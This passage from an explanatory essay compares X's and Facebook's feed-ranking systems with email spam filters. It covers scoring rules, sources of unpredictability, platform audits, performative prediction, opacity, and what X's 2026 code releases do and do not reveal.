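multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third 43.75 percent and the fourth about 34 percent. The multiplier never falls below 25 percent, however often the author posts. People at X chose the formula's shape and both settings, and no part of it is learned.

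Another rule multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author. If the club member follows the clubmate who took the sunrise photo but not the coach, the coach's score falls from 0.093 to 0.070, and the photo comes first with 0.077. According to JOPR, X has also added 15 points to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. If the clubmate follows the member back, the reply weight for the photo rises from 5 to 20 and its score nearly triples, to 0.227. The boost has no effect on a post if the model predicts no chance that the member will reply to it.

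Other rules have narrower purposes. One can lift a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth or sixteenth place, to give small accounts some exposure. Another removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian law during the country's 2026 elections, and a programmer has quoted the statute in a comment above the code. In July 2026 X also began to favour replies from people the user follows when it orders the replies under a post (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

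X's software then looks among roughly the top 150 posts for a set that has high scores but not too many similar posts. A single setting controls the balance between score and variety. X has it at 0.65, on a scale where only the scores would count at 1 and variety would matter most at 0. JOPR reports that the software then puts the chosen posts back in order of their scores.

The display also has its own rules. The system selects 50 posts to show 35 because it checks some of them for banned or sensitive material only after ranking and needs spares. Suggestions of accounts to follow go in the sixth position. Ad-placement software can move ordinary posts so that each ad sits next to suitable material, so the final order may differ from the ranking.

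### Facebook's feed

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026) describes how the company ranks posts from the friends, pages and groups a user follows. The system gathers these posts, leaving out any that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Further models predict what the user will do with each post. The system turns the predictions into a relevance score, sorts the posts and adjusts the mix so that, for instance, several videos do not appear in a row. Separate systems handle suggested posts and ads.

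Meta's sequence is largely the same as X's. The clearest difference is in the models' inputs. Meta lists many of the signals behind its predictions, and most are the kind of hand-engineered feature that X says it has dropped. For example, to estimate how likely someone is to scroll past a post, Meta uses the number of times that person has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past seven days. Another signal is how many times the person has watched a video for more than 30 seconds in the past 14 days. Someone at Meta had to choose these time periods and the 30-second threshold.

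A reader can understand each of these signals and still not know how the system will use them. Quickly scrolling past a friend's holiday photos probably makes their next ones less likely to appear near the top, but the size of the effect depends on parameters that Meta has fitted to data. Some signals are themselves learned. To predict whether a user will press "Show more", one of Meta's models uses an embedding of the user, a list of numbers like those Phoenix makes. Meta's page doesn't give the weights for combining the predictions, so nobody outside the company could repeat the sunrise calculation for Facebook.

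Meta says it aims to show people what they will find most valuable, but nearly all the predictions it lists are about actions, such as whether the user will open a post in full screen, look at the list of people who liked it, or follow a link and how long they will spend there. Users can influence the result more directly by pressing "Show more" or "Show less" on a post, which temporarily raises or lowers the score of that post and similar ones. They can also choose favourites, whose posts Facebook places higher, or switch to a reverse-chronological feed.

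### Spam filters inside feeds

Feeds also contain spam filters. X's code includes classifiers that detect spam, and after ranking, a visibility filter removes posts identified as spam. Facebook users can report a post as spam, much as Gmail users can report an email.

X filters posts more strictly when the viewer does not follow the author. JOPR found 26 checks that apply only in that case. One of them uses a label called "Spam High Recall". A high-recall filter is meant to catch as much spam as possible, even if that means more false positives. If X wrongly labels the coach's post as spam, people who follow the coach can still see it, but X will not recommend it to anyone else.

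The reasoning is the same as in Sahami and colleagues' work on email, where greater harm from losing wanted messages called for a higher threshold. Hiding a post from someone who asked to see that author's posts does more harm than failing to recommend it to a stranger who wouldn't have missed it. X therefore has different rules for the two cases. In both, a learned classifier may assign the label, but people decided what happens to a post that has it.

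The email threshold can even be written as a small value model. With the earlier nine-to-one cost for losing wanted mail, the filter should deliver a message whenever this score is above zero:

score = 9 × P(wanted) − 1 × P(spam)

An email with a 67 percent chance of being spam scores 9 × 0.33 − 0.67 = 2.3 and goes to the inbox. One with a 95 percent chance scores −0.5 and goes to the spam folder. The 90 percent threshold gives the same results. The filter multiplies learned probabilities by weights that people chose and adds the products, as X does with its sixty predictions. Human-written rules therefore do not set spam filters apart from feeds. X's feed has dozens of such rules before, inside and after its learned model, and Gmail's filter uses neural networks for much of its filtering.

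## Why a deterministic system can still be unpredictable

After engineers stop training a ranking model, its parameters stay fixed until the next update. A computer scores a post by multiplying and adding numbers in an order set by the program, so the same post and user history give the same score. In principle, a person could do the calculation by hand and get the same score, but at one multiplication a second, it would take more than 30 years to use each of a billion parameters once.

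Graham's spam filter works the same way once its table of word probabilities is complete, except that combining fifteen of them by hand takes only minutes. So determinism does not distinguish a frozen feed from a frozen filter. But nobody who opens an app or a mailbox has both a frozen model and a complete list of its inputs.

### Where surprises come from

Users can't see some of the input. According to nisalrenuja's walkthrough of X's published code, the ranking model takes up to 128 entries from the user's engagement history, and few people could remember all of their last 128.

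A platform may also use what people do on other websites. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) tested whether reading news elsewhere changes what YouTube recommends. They ran 100 automated browsers that were not logged in to Google. Each watched a sports video on YouTube, and all but a control group then visited 20 news articles a day for five days. In Chrome, which allows Google's trackers, the recommended videos became more similar to false claims that fact-checkers had catalogued, by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In a browser that blocks trackers, they did not. The shift is tiny and the results are preliminary. Such an influence involves no chance, but a user could hardly notice it, let alone allow for it. Spam filters have hidden inputs too, such as strangers' complaints about the same sender.

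A hidden input can reorder a feed even if it changes a score only slightly. With X's August weights and its discount for authors the user does not follow, the sunrise photo beat the coach's post by 0.077 to 0.070. If the model put the chance of a reply to the coach at 4.2 percent instead of 4, the coach's post would score just over 0.077 and come first, because the photo's score is just under 0.077. A small change can also alter a spam filter's decision when an email scores 4.9 against a threshold of 5. But the filter has one threshold, and most emails are presumably far from it, whereas a list of 500 ranked posts has 499 neighbouring pairs, and any pair with close scores can swap.

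A post's place in the feed also depends on other posts' scores. X scores each post independently, but if three posts with higher scores arrive, the photo drops three places even though its own score hasn't changed. Nothing in the software is random here, but the club member could not have known what other people would post. Spam filters largely lack this source of unpredictability because an email does not have to outscore other emails to reach the inbox.

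Both systems also change between visits. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that when X released its code in January 2026, Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on the changes. Email providers retrain their filters to keep up with spammers. Retraining a word-counting filter on the same mail produces the same table every time. But engineers usually start training a neural network from random parameters and shuffle the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models by chance. This can affect Gmail's neural filters as well as X's ranker.

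Companies also run A/B tests, in which they give a random share of users a new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Two members of the running club who follow the same accounts may see different feeds because they are in different test groups. Engineers commonly assign the groups by hashing each account's ID number, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force picks its committee. An engineer can repeat the assignment exactly, but the member can't predict it. Email providers can test filters in the same way.

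Designers have a stronger reason to build deliberate risk-taking into feeds than into filters. A feed that showed the club member nothing but running videos would never gather data on whether they also like baking. Engineers use the term "exploration" for occasionally showing something unfamiliar, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on recommendation algorithms singles out TikTok for its emphasis on it. Some methods pick the unfamiliar items at random, and others use a formula that favours items the model has little data on. A spam filter could likewise deliver an occasional suspicious email to see what the recipient does with it, but this is riskier because the recipient might give away a password, whereas a dull video only wastes a few seconds.

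Even a feed's random choices usually come from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If the seed counts as part of the internal state, a feed that explores at random is still deterministic. Users still can't predict its choices because they don't have the seed.

Finally, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. Computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Rounding is one reason a language model can give different answers to the same question. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service.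 A different batch size can change how the software groups its additions, and therefore how it rounds them. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish their work in a varying order.

Someone who knew the whole batch could in principle repeat the result, so this variation is closer to the effect of a hidden input than to randomness. X's ranker and Gmail's newer filters use the same type of network as language models, so they probably vary in the same way. But a difference in the last few digits of a score matters only when two posts are almost exactly tied or an email is almost exactly at the spam threshold.

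### Twin accounts on TikTok

Researchers outside a platform can measure the combined effect by running automated accounts that behave identically. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues did this in January and February 2025 for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). In the basic set-up, two accounts each went through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart, and watched every video to the end or for two minutes, whichever came first. The researchers paired each video from one account with each video from the other and calculated the share of hashtags the two videos had in common. The average was 10 percent for these two accounts and 11 percent across all the accounts with the same set-up, with a range from 2 to 28. An earlier study that they were trying to reproduce had found 35 percent.

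These figures make the feeds look more different than they were. Because the measure compares every video with every other, even the videos within one account's feed were only about 20 percent similar to each other, so it is better to compare the figures with 20 percent than with 100. The researchers also tried a looser measure, which counts two videos as similar if they share any hashtag or if one video's hashtag contains the other's. By that measure, American accounts with the same set-up were 80 to 90 percent similar.

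The variation does not prove that TikTok's software makes random choices. The accounts had different names, email addresses and dates of birth, and TikTok banned some of them as bots. The pool of videos also changed constantly, which Mosnar and colleagues think can alter the findings of audits that start only a few days apart. But when they repeated some of their experiments with new accounts at around the same time, they found no significant differences in the overall results.

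It is easier to predict what kind of video a feed will show than which particular video. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave 12 automated accounts an interest in gaming, 12 an interest in food and 12 an interest in both. A language model checked whether each video's description and hashtags matched the account's interest. If they did, the account rewatched the video, liked it and followed its creator. On average, TikTok began to show the gaming accounts many more matching videos after 66 videos, and the food accounts after 140. Over the whole experiment, 67 percent of the videos shown to the gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52 percent of those shown to the food accounts were about food.

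Someone who guessed "gaming" every time would therefore have been right about two times in three. Knowing the topic of the previous video would hardly have helped, because the next one was about gaming 68.4 percent of the time after a gaming video and 67 percent of the time after any other. Real people have less consistent tastes than these accounts, so their feeds are probably harder to guess even at this level.

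The platforms' own predictions about individuals are also uncertain. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, users engaged with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms and with slightly more than 5 percent on TikTok. Predictions can still be accurate when engagement is this low. If a model gives each of 100 posts a 1 percent chance of a like and the user likes one of them, the model predicted the total correctly but not which post the user would like. The essay similarly describes the algorithms as imprecise about single users but accurate in the aggregate.

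### One music market, eight histories

Whether a post will spread is a harder question, because it depends on what many people do after seeing what others have done. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied this by running the same market several times. They built a website with 48 songs by bands that visitors were very unlikely to know. The visitors, mostly from a site popular with American teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download the songs for free.

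The website randomly assigned 20 percent of visitors to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight separate "worlds", each with 10 percent of the visitors, where they also saw how many people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. The researchers did this twice, with 7,149 people and then with 7,192. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. This ranking rule was about as simple and open as one can be, since the download count appeared next to each song and any visitor could check the order.

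The worlds still produced different hits. The researchers measured the difference by comparing each song's share of downloads between worlds and averaging the gaps across all 28 pairs. A song with 6 percent of the downloads in one world and 2 percent in another has a gap of 4 percentage points. The gaps were larger between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently, and larger in the second experiment than in the first. The most popular songs also took a bigger share of the downloads when people could see the counts.

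Quality, which the researchers measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still made a difference. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

All eight worlds had the same songs, the same rule and similar visitors. They differed in who happened to arrive first and what those people downloaded. In the second experiment each world recorded about 1,000 downloads, or roughly 20 per song, so a handful of early ones could move a song up the column, where later visitors were more likely to try it. The software also added a little randomness by shuffling songs with equal counts for each visitor, and at the start all 48 were tied. But the worlds also diverged in the first experiment, where the counts didn't affect the order.

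The comparison between the two experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each, because more than the order of the songs changed. The layout also changed, and the share of women among the participants rose from 36 to 74 percent, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had much effect.

A visitor to the second experiment who knew the download counts could have predicted the order of the songs exactly, except for ties. But knowing only the songs and the ranking rule would not have been enough to predict which song would be at the top when the experiment ended. Publishing a ranking rule can therefore make one person's list easy to predict without letting anyone predict which songs will become hits.

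The experiment is weaker evidence about personalised feeds, which it did not test, because everyone in a world saw the same chart. Personalisation might reduce the effect of early luck, since a song could reach the people who like that style without first climbing a common chart. It might also increase that effect, if the model uses the first few reactions to a song to predict everyone else's. The researchers expect social influence to be far stronger outside the experiment, where people talk to each other and are also influenced by advertisers and critics.

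*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, tested the effect of false popularity figures. The researchers inverted the true ranking of the songs and let the market continue. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

### Which posts spread

Resharing on social media can magnify luck in a similar way. In a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, a post spreads twice through the same network, and users have the same probability of resharing it each time. The post reaches far more people in one run than in the other, and the two runs reach different parts of the network.

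The essay also describes a 2016 study that tried to predict how many retweets a tweet would get from its content and its author. The best model explained no more than half of the variation. It was hardly more accurate than a model that used only facts about the author, such as the number of followers and how well past tweets had done. An author's followers stay much the same from one tweet to the next, so the model was little help in predicting which of a person's own tweets would spread most. Newer models may make better use of the text.

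Such large swings make it hard for creators to tell bad luck from suppression. On TikTok, an account's most viewed video was on average 64 times as popular as its median video, according to a 2022 paper that the essay cites. In another of the essay's simulations, making users 10 percent less likely to see a post barely changed its reach, but making them 20 percent less likely cut it to a tenth.

Outside researchers have a similar problem. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) looked for account-level effects on reach and found none. It warns that outsiders can easily produce a result that looks significant, but that it is hard to produce one that withstands scrutiny. Better evidence would require records of who saw what, or an experiment in which the platform randomly varies visibility.

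Email has a milder version of this dependence on early reactions, since the first complaints about a sender count against its later mail.

### Models that change their own data

Unlike the rule in the music market, which never changed, a feed's model learns from the results of its own choices. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

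One of their mathematical examples also fits a feed. Suppose the club member would watch 70 percent of running videos if the feed gave them no special prominence. The feed makes a video more prominent when its model is more confident, and each percentage point of prediction above 50 adds a fifth of a point to the share the member actually watches:

share watched = 70 + 0.2 × (prediction − 50)

Engineers train a model before the platform gives the videos extra prominence, and it predicts that the member will watch 70 percent of them. With the extra prominence, the member watches 74 percent. The engineers retrain the model on the new data, so it predicts 74 percent, and the member watches 74.8. The next two rounds give 74.96 and 74.992, and later rounds approach 75. At 75 the prediction matches the behaviour it helps to cause, so further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call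 such a model performatively stable. In the platform's logs it would look perfectly accurate, although the member would watch only 70 percent of the videos without the extra prominence.

Retraining does not always lead to stable predictions. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each round of retraining produces the opposite of the last prediction, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Every step is deterministic, and anyone who knows the rule can predict the whole sequence, but someone who saw only the latest prediction and expected the next one to be similar would be wrong every time.

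Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. The condition is

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε measures how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change, γ measures how sharply the model's error rises around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. Above this limit, retraining may never settle. The proof also assumes that the error has a single lowest point, which is generally not true of large neural networks, so it gives no guarantee for X's feed or Gmail's filter.

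*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), which mentions recommender systems as a case, proves stability for a broad class of methods that keep updating as data arrive. The result applies to methods that, in the long run, do almost as well on average as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. But a stable model still has new posts to rank every minute, so knowing that it is stable would not let the club member predict what comes next.

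The contest between spammers and filters resembles the sequence that never settles, since spammers answer each round of retraining with new spellings. Perdomo and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation, in which people alter what a model measures to get a better result, as a special case of performative prediction. In the standard version, the alteration does not change the correct answer, so an unwanted advertisement with a misspelled word is still unwanted.

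Creators also adapt to feeds, but they often change the substance of what they post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites evidence that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Viewers adapt too, and Arcamona and colleagues point to users who deliberately click on certain posts to train the feed to show them what they want. They also describe how popular creators get more exposure, which brings them more engagement and then still more exposure. Unlike the spam filter, the feed predicts behaviour that it has partly caused, so the correct prediction changes along with the data used to make it.

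Spam filters also have this problem to some degree. Few people check their spam folder, so recipients seldom correct a filter that diverts an email they wanted. The lack of complaints can look like evidence that the filter was right, and the sender's next message may go to spam too.

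## What is hidden in each system, and what disclosure reveals

Suppose the running club secretary's email lands in a member's spam folder, and a post by the running coach reaches hardly anyone on X. Neither the secretary nor the coach can find out why the software treated their message as it did. A system can be opaque to people for different reasons, and what would help them depends on the reason.

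Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons people may be unable to understand how an algorithm works. A company may keep its system secret. A person may lack the skill to read code. Or a learned system may weigh so many inputs at once that its calculation doesn't match any reasoning that even a skilled person with full access could follow.

Burrell illustrated this mismatch with a spam filter. The filter checked which words from a fixed list appeared in an email, ignoring their order and cutting each to its stem, so that "guarantee" and "guaranteed" counted as one word. Training had given every word a weight, and the filter added up the weights of the words it found. None of this was secret, and Burrell could list the words that counted most towards spam. The list included "click" and "guarantee", as expected, but "our" ranked first, with "will" and "please"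 close behind.

Burrell then considered a well-known scam in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help moving it. A person recognises the story at once. The filter has no representation of a story and classifies the email by adding up weights, many of them for ordinary words. Anyone could print those weights as a complete account of the decision, but the list would not contain the kind of reason a person would give. Graham saw being able to look up any word's probability as an advantage, and Burrell's example shows its limits. Her filter was also far simpler than Gmail's current one.

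Burrell attributes the difficulty to the way code and data interact. Each may be understandable on its own, but training combines them into weights that nobody wrote.

Burrell explains why a person might not understand a system, and Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things there are to understand: the algorithm, how programmers realised it in code, and what happened when the code ran on particular hardware and data. Someone can know one of these without the others. For example, someone could know that X has filters that decide which replies to check for spam, partly by counting followers, without knowing the numbers the filters use. *Demoted, but not labelled*, by Onyx Digital Intelligence, reports that two of these filters use a setting with the same name in the code, but its value is 15,000 in one and 1,000 in the other. Even with those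 numbers, the coach would need a record of the run to know whether X checked a particular reply last Thursday.

Creel looks for the kind of transparency most useful for the task. The secretary needs a record of one run, such as the report that SpamAssassin can attach to an email. A researcher looking for political bias would learn little from one such report and need the code or a great many runs.

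### Who can see what

Gmail users can open the spam folder to see which messages the filter marked as spam and check for mistakes. They can't see which signals led to that classification, and they never see mail that the server refused. X's users see the order of the posts but not their scores, and X has no folder of the posts that its software left out.

Most users also can't read code, so publishing it helps them only if someone explains it. X's August 2026 release has 370,523 lines, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, and the most widely circulated summary came from an AI account, Grok Bot.

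Senders can read Google's published requirements, but an email that goes to the spam folder doesn't normally bounce, so the secretary may never learn what happened to it. The coach can at least see views fall.

Outside researchers often have to set up accounts and watch what happens, as Iqbal and colleagues did with Gmail and Mosnar and colleagues did with TikTok. They control what their own accounts do, but the companies keep the records of how other users have reacted.

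Engineers inside the company have the code, the trained parameters and the logs, so secrecy and lack of skill are much smaller problems for them, but the mismatch remains. An engineer at Google can't simply inspect a neural network to see why it flagged an email as spam, and an engineer at X can't see that way why the ranking model predicted that the member would reply to the coach.

### What X has published

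A company can choose to end secrecy, and X's code releases are a useful test of how much opacity remains when one does. According to PPC Land, Musk promised on January 10, 2026 to publish within seven days all the code X uses to recommend posts and ads. The first version appeared on January 20, and larger ones followed in May and August.

| What X published in 2026 | January | May | August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
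| Order of the steps and scoring formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of each action | No | No | Yes |
| Trained ranking model | No | Small demonstration model | Small demonstration model |
| Code that trains the production model | No | No | Yes |
| Training data from real users | No | No | No |

X withheld the weights from its January release for security reasons. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who called the release "redacted". He worried that it appeared to let outsiders audit the feed when it did not.

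The May release let people rank posts on their own computers with the demonstration model, but the code for serving the real feed was incomplete. In *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, Roberg found that this code referred to more than sixty named settings, including the weights for likes and reports, in a module that X had left out.

The two posts from the earlier example show how much the missing weights matter. The model gave the sunrise photo a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, and gave the coach's post 2 percent and 4 percent. If those are the only two actions that count, the coach's post comes first when

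0.02 × like weight + 0.04 × reply weight > 0.10 × like weight + 0.01 × reply weight

This simplifies to a reply weight more than about 2.7 times the like weight. In May, an outsider could not have worked out which post would win, even knowing the formula and the model's predictions. In August, X published weights of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, so outsiders can now work it out.

X did not keep to its schedule of a release every four weeks, which would have meant four updates by mid-May. X's May notes describe one update, and *X just open sourced its algorithm* found only two entries in the code's history on May 15. The August release came about 13 weeks later.

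In July Musk went further, promising to publish all the code involved in X's systems the next month and to have third parties audit it. According to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026), a Chinese news report, the auditors would check whether the code X runs matches the code it publishes. X had not yet named any auditors or described how they would work. Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

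The August release covers only the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You feed, much less than X's full codebase. Still, Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the published code is roughly 10 to 15 times its previous size. Antipov adds that X supplied synthetic data and reduced settings, so outsiders can experiment without X's servers.

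### What an outsider can now predict

With the weights, an outsider can calculate how much a prediction would have to change for two posts to swap places. They can also test popular theories about the feed, such as the idea that a group can push a post down the feed by reporting it en masse. According to X's comments in the code, which Antipov describes, a report affects ranking only if the person reporting saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post from there should therefore have little effect.

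Antipov also found a label whose name indicates it is reserved for emergencies. The code shows that the label puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of home feeds, but not whether X has ever used it.

The outsider still can't calculate the predictions, because X has not released the production model's parameters. Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that the production model has more layers than the demonstration model, but X has not said how many more. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists other gaps, including the ads auction, the code that builds each user's history, and several cut-offs whose values X has replaced with 9.99.

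According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, Musk proposed a test in 2023 of whether outsiders could determine what the feed would show a user. The August release comes closest to passing where a written rule removes a post, such as one containing a muted word. It doesn't let outsiders determine the order of most other posts. If X published the production parameters, someone with the same inputs could run the model and get nearly the same scores. They could then predict the feed without understanding it, because the parameters would explain a prediction even less well than Burrell's list of word weights explained a verdict.

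Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the assumption that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it. Readers of X's published code can't confirm that X runs the same code on its servers. Outsiders can propose changes, and X has said its engineers will consider them, but X decides which to adopt.

X said its aim for August was to let people "answer for themselves" whether a platform is limiting their reach and why they see particular content, according to Social Media Today. To do this, it began testing Under the Hood, a tool that gives authors totals for the labels that may have limited their visibility in the previous month. Roboin Blog (2026) describes one user who had access by August 31 and got a report for July. From such a report, the coach could learn that X had labelled some posts as spam, but not why one post reached so few people.

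The tool may also miss some demotions. Onyx Digital Intelligence found that when one of X's systems gives a reply the lowest ranking score, it normally attaches a label too. If the author is a government account or has a high internal reputation score, the system skips the label but still lowers the reply's ranking. If the tool shows only labels, as X's description suggests, it would not show those authors that their replies had been demoted.

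### Secrecy and gaming

Companies often defend secrecy by arguing that people would otherwise game the system. This argument is strong for spam filters. A spammer can send millions of messages at almost no cost. With a copy of Gmail's filter, a spammer could keep altering a message until it passed, even though recipients would still not want it.

Even spam filters don't need to keep everything secret. Anyone can download SpamAssassin and test a message against its rules. Graham published his method but relied on spammers not seeing each user's table of word probabilities. Google publishes its exact limit on complaints, which helps spammers little because the main way to stay under it is to send mail that few people report. Learning that a filter looks for the word "click" would help them much more, because they can leave the word out. Publishing a rule is dangerous mainly when faking compliance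 is easier than behaving as the rule's designers want.

X made a similar distinction in August. It published the weights it had withheld in January, but not the instructions it gives to a language model that looks for coordinated spam in replies. A programmer explained in a code comment that the omission was meant to "reduce gameability".

But the parts of this filter that X did publish may help spammers more than the missing instructions would. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, the filter does not check replies in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, and it discards any finding that involves only one post. A spammer who has read the code can target smaller accounts or leave a single reply in each thread, although X's other filters may still catch it. The filter also clears a reply if the thread's author has already replied to that account, but this rule is harder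 to exploit because the spammer would first have to get a reply from the author.

Feeds contain spam filters and systems that detect fake accounts liking one another's posts, and the case for secrecy applies to those parts too. It is weaker for the ranking weights. An author who learns that X gives a copied link 40 times the weight of a like still has to raise the predicted chance that viewers will copy the link. If the author does this by writing something people want to send to their friends, X gets the behavior it wanted. But the author might also beg for copied links or provoke people into sharing, and it is hard to tell where ordinary effort ends and gaming begins, whereas a spammer who misspells "winner" is clearly trying to evade the filter.

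Secrecy also doesn't stop creators from learning what works, since they can see how each post does. A marketing firm with hundreds of accounts can run far more trials than the coach can, so hiding the weights may put amateurs at a disadvantage to the professionals it is supposed to restrain. Spammers can also experiment by sending test messages to their own Gmail accounts. But if they send the successful version to the public, complaints give Google the data to block it.

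Hiding the weights also hurts users. When Twitter published its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute acknowledged the risk of gaming, but it also pointed out that negative feedback had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking posts they didn't want. The code also gave evidence of a boost for paying subscribers, though CSMaP noted that people had already inferred this from an announcement by Musk.

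Only data on manipulation before and after August could show how much keeping the weights secret had protected X. But by publishing the weights, X at least showed that it no longer considered them too dangerous to reveal.

### Whether opacity can be the difference

In one respect, X's feed is now less secret than Gmail's filter. Anyone can look up how much weight the feed gives to a like, but Google has not published the corresponding numbers for its filter. If secrecy explained why people trust filters and are wary of feeds, they should be warier of Gmail's filter than of X's feed. Lack of skill doesn't separate the two systems either, because most users couldn't read either one's code. The mismatch with human reasoning doesn't separate them, since both rely on large neural networks. A small word-counting filter is much easier to understand than X's feed, but so is a feed that uses a few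 written rules like the one about Nicole and Dia.

People who think opacity is the difference can fairly reply that hidden workings matter more when the goal is also unclear or contested. Most people agree on what a spam filter should do with most emails. A member who finds the club's email in the spam folder knows that the filter has made a mistake, even without knowing how it works. But if the coach's post appears above the sunrise photo, the member can't tell whether the model misjudged their interests, X wanted more replies or the coach paid for a subscription. Stanford HAI reported that X's feed treats outrage as interest, but this is an error only if the feed is supposed to show people what interests them, since a model built to predict angry replies might be working as intended.

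The dispute over political email fits this reply. Google was equally secretive about how Gmail filtered pill advertisements and campaign mail, but it was campaign mail that led a party to sue and the FTC chairman to threaten an investigation. Few people think Gmail should deliver more pill advertisements, but people do disagree about which fundraising emails it should stop. The parties also had large sums at stake, so disagreement over the goal may be only part of the explanation.

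However, this response makes opacity only an aggravating factor, so any difference in kind would have to lie in the goal. Disclosure can make a goal clearer without making it less contested. The August code shows that X gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, but publishing more code would not settle whether it should.

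## How well people can predict a ranking algorithm

Nobody can tell from a neural network's parameters why it put one post above another, but people can predict many things they can't explain, such as what a refrigerator's dial will do. Popowski and colleagues proposed a theory of when people can predict what an algorithm will do, and tested it on 25 ways of ranking social media posts. In their view, people's ability to predict a ranking depends much more on whether it sorts posts by an idea they already have than on how complex the software is.

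### Available, compact and aligned

On this theory, people build a mental model in steps. They notice what a system responds to, combine these observations into an idea, and use it to predict what the system will do next. Any of these steps can fail, so Popowski and colleagues set a condition for each.

An algorithm is available if the concept behind it comes readily to mind. A feed sorted by likes is available because every post displays its likes, but one sorted by how many bananas each author ate that day is not.

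A ranking algorithm is compact if its behaviour forms a single idea. Several measurements can count as one idea if people are used to grouping them, as many do when they call likes, replies and shares "engagement". Software that flags ten dog breeds with nothing in common is not compact, and even a dog expert would struggle to work out the full list.

It is aligned if it applies the concept as the person would. Software that is meant to tell dogs from cats but often gets them wrong is not aligned. Nor is a measure of humour, for someone who disagrees with the people who labelled its training data. (In AI research, "alignment" more often means that a system pursues the goals people want it to.)

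According to the theory, people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three conditions. Whether it does depends on who is predicting, but not on how many parameters the algorithm has or whether people wrote its rules. For example, a feed that removed whatever US hate speech law forbids might be compact for a specialist in the First Amendment but baffling to everyone else.

Someone who has found the right concept, and applies it as the software does, will get the same answers as the software almost by definition. The questions left to test were whether people can find the concept just by looking at a feed, and whether they can predict the ranking without it.

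### Twenty-five rankings

Popowski and colleagues preregistered their hypothesis and recruited 1,250 people in the United States, about 50 for each algorithm. Each participant saw a feed of political Twitter posts ranked by one of the 25 algorithms, but did not know which one. Each post showed its text, date and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views.

The feed began with six posts that the algorithm had ranked very high and six that it had ranked very low. Participants had to study it for at least a minute and could ask for more posts. They then saw ten pairs of new posts and predicted which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, learning each time whether they were right. After this practice, they were tested on another 30 pairs without feedback.

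The researchers decided which conditions each algorithm met, and included at least two algorithms for every combination. These are some of them:

| Ranking | Available | Compact | Aligned | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 80% or more |
| Writing quality, as rated by the language model GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 80% or more |
| Most first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes | About 60% or less |
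| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes | About 60% or less |
| Writing quality, but in reverse for some posts, depending on their likes | Yes | No | Yes | About 60% or less |
| How factual a post sounds, with some posts swapped at random | Yes | Yes | No | About 60% or less |

On average, participants were right 85 percent of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54 percent of the time when it did not. Guessing would give 50 percent. Out of 30 pairs, that is 25 or 26 correct answers compared with 16. Accuracy did not overlap between the two groups of algorithms. It was 79.6 percent for the hardest of the five that met all three conditions and 61.6 percent for the easiest of the other twenty. Meeting only one or two conditions did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

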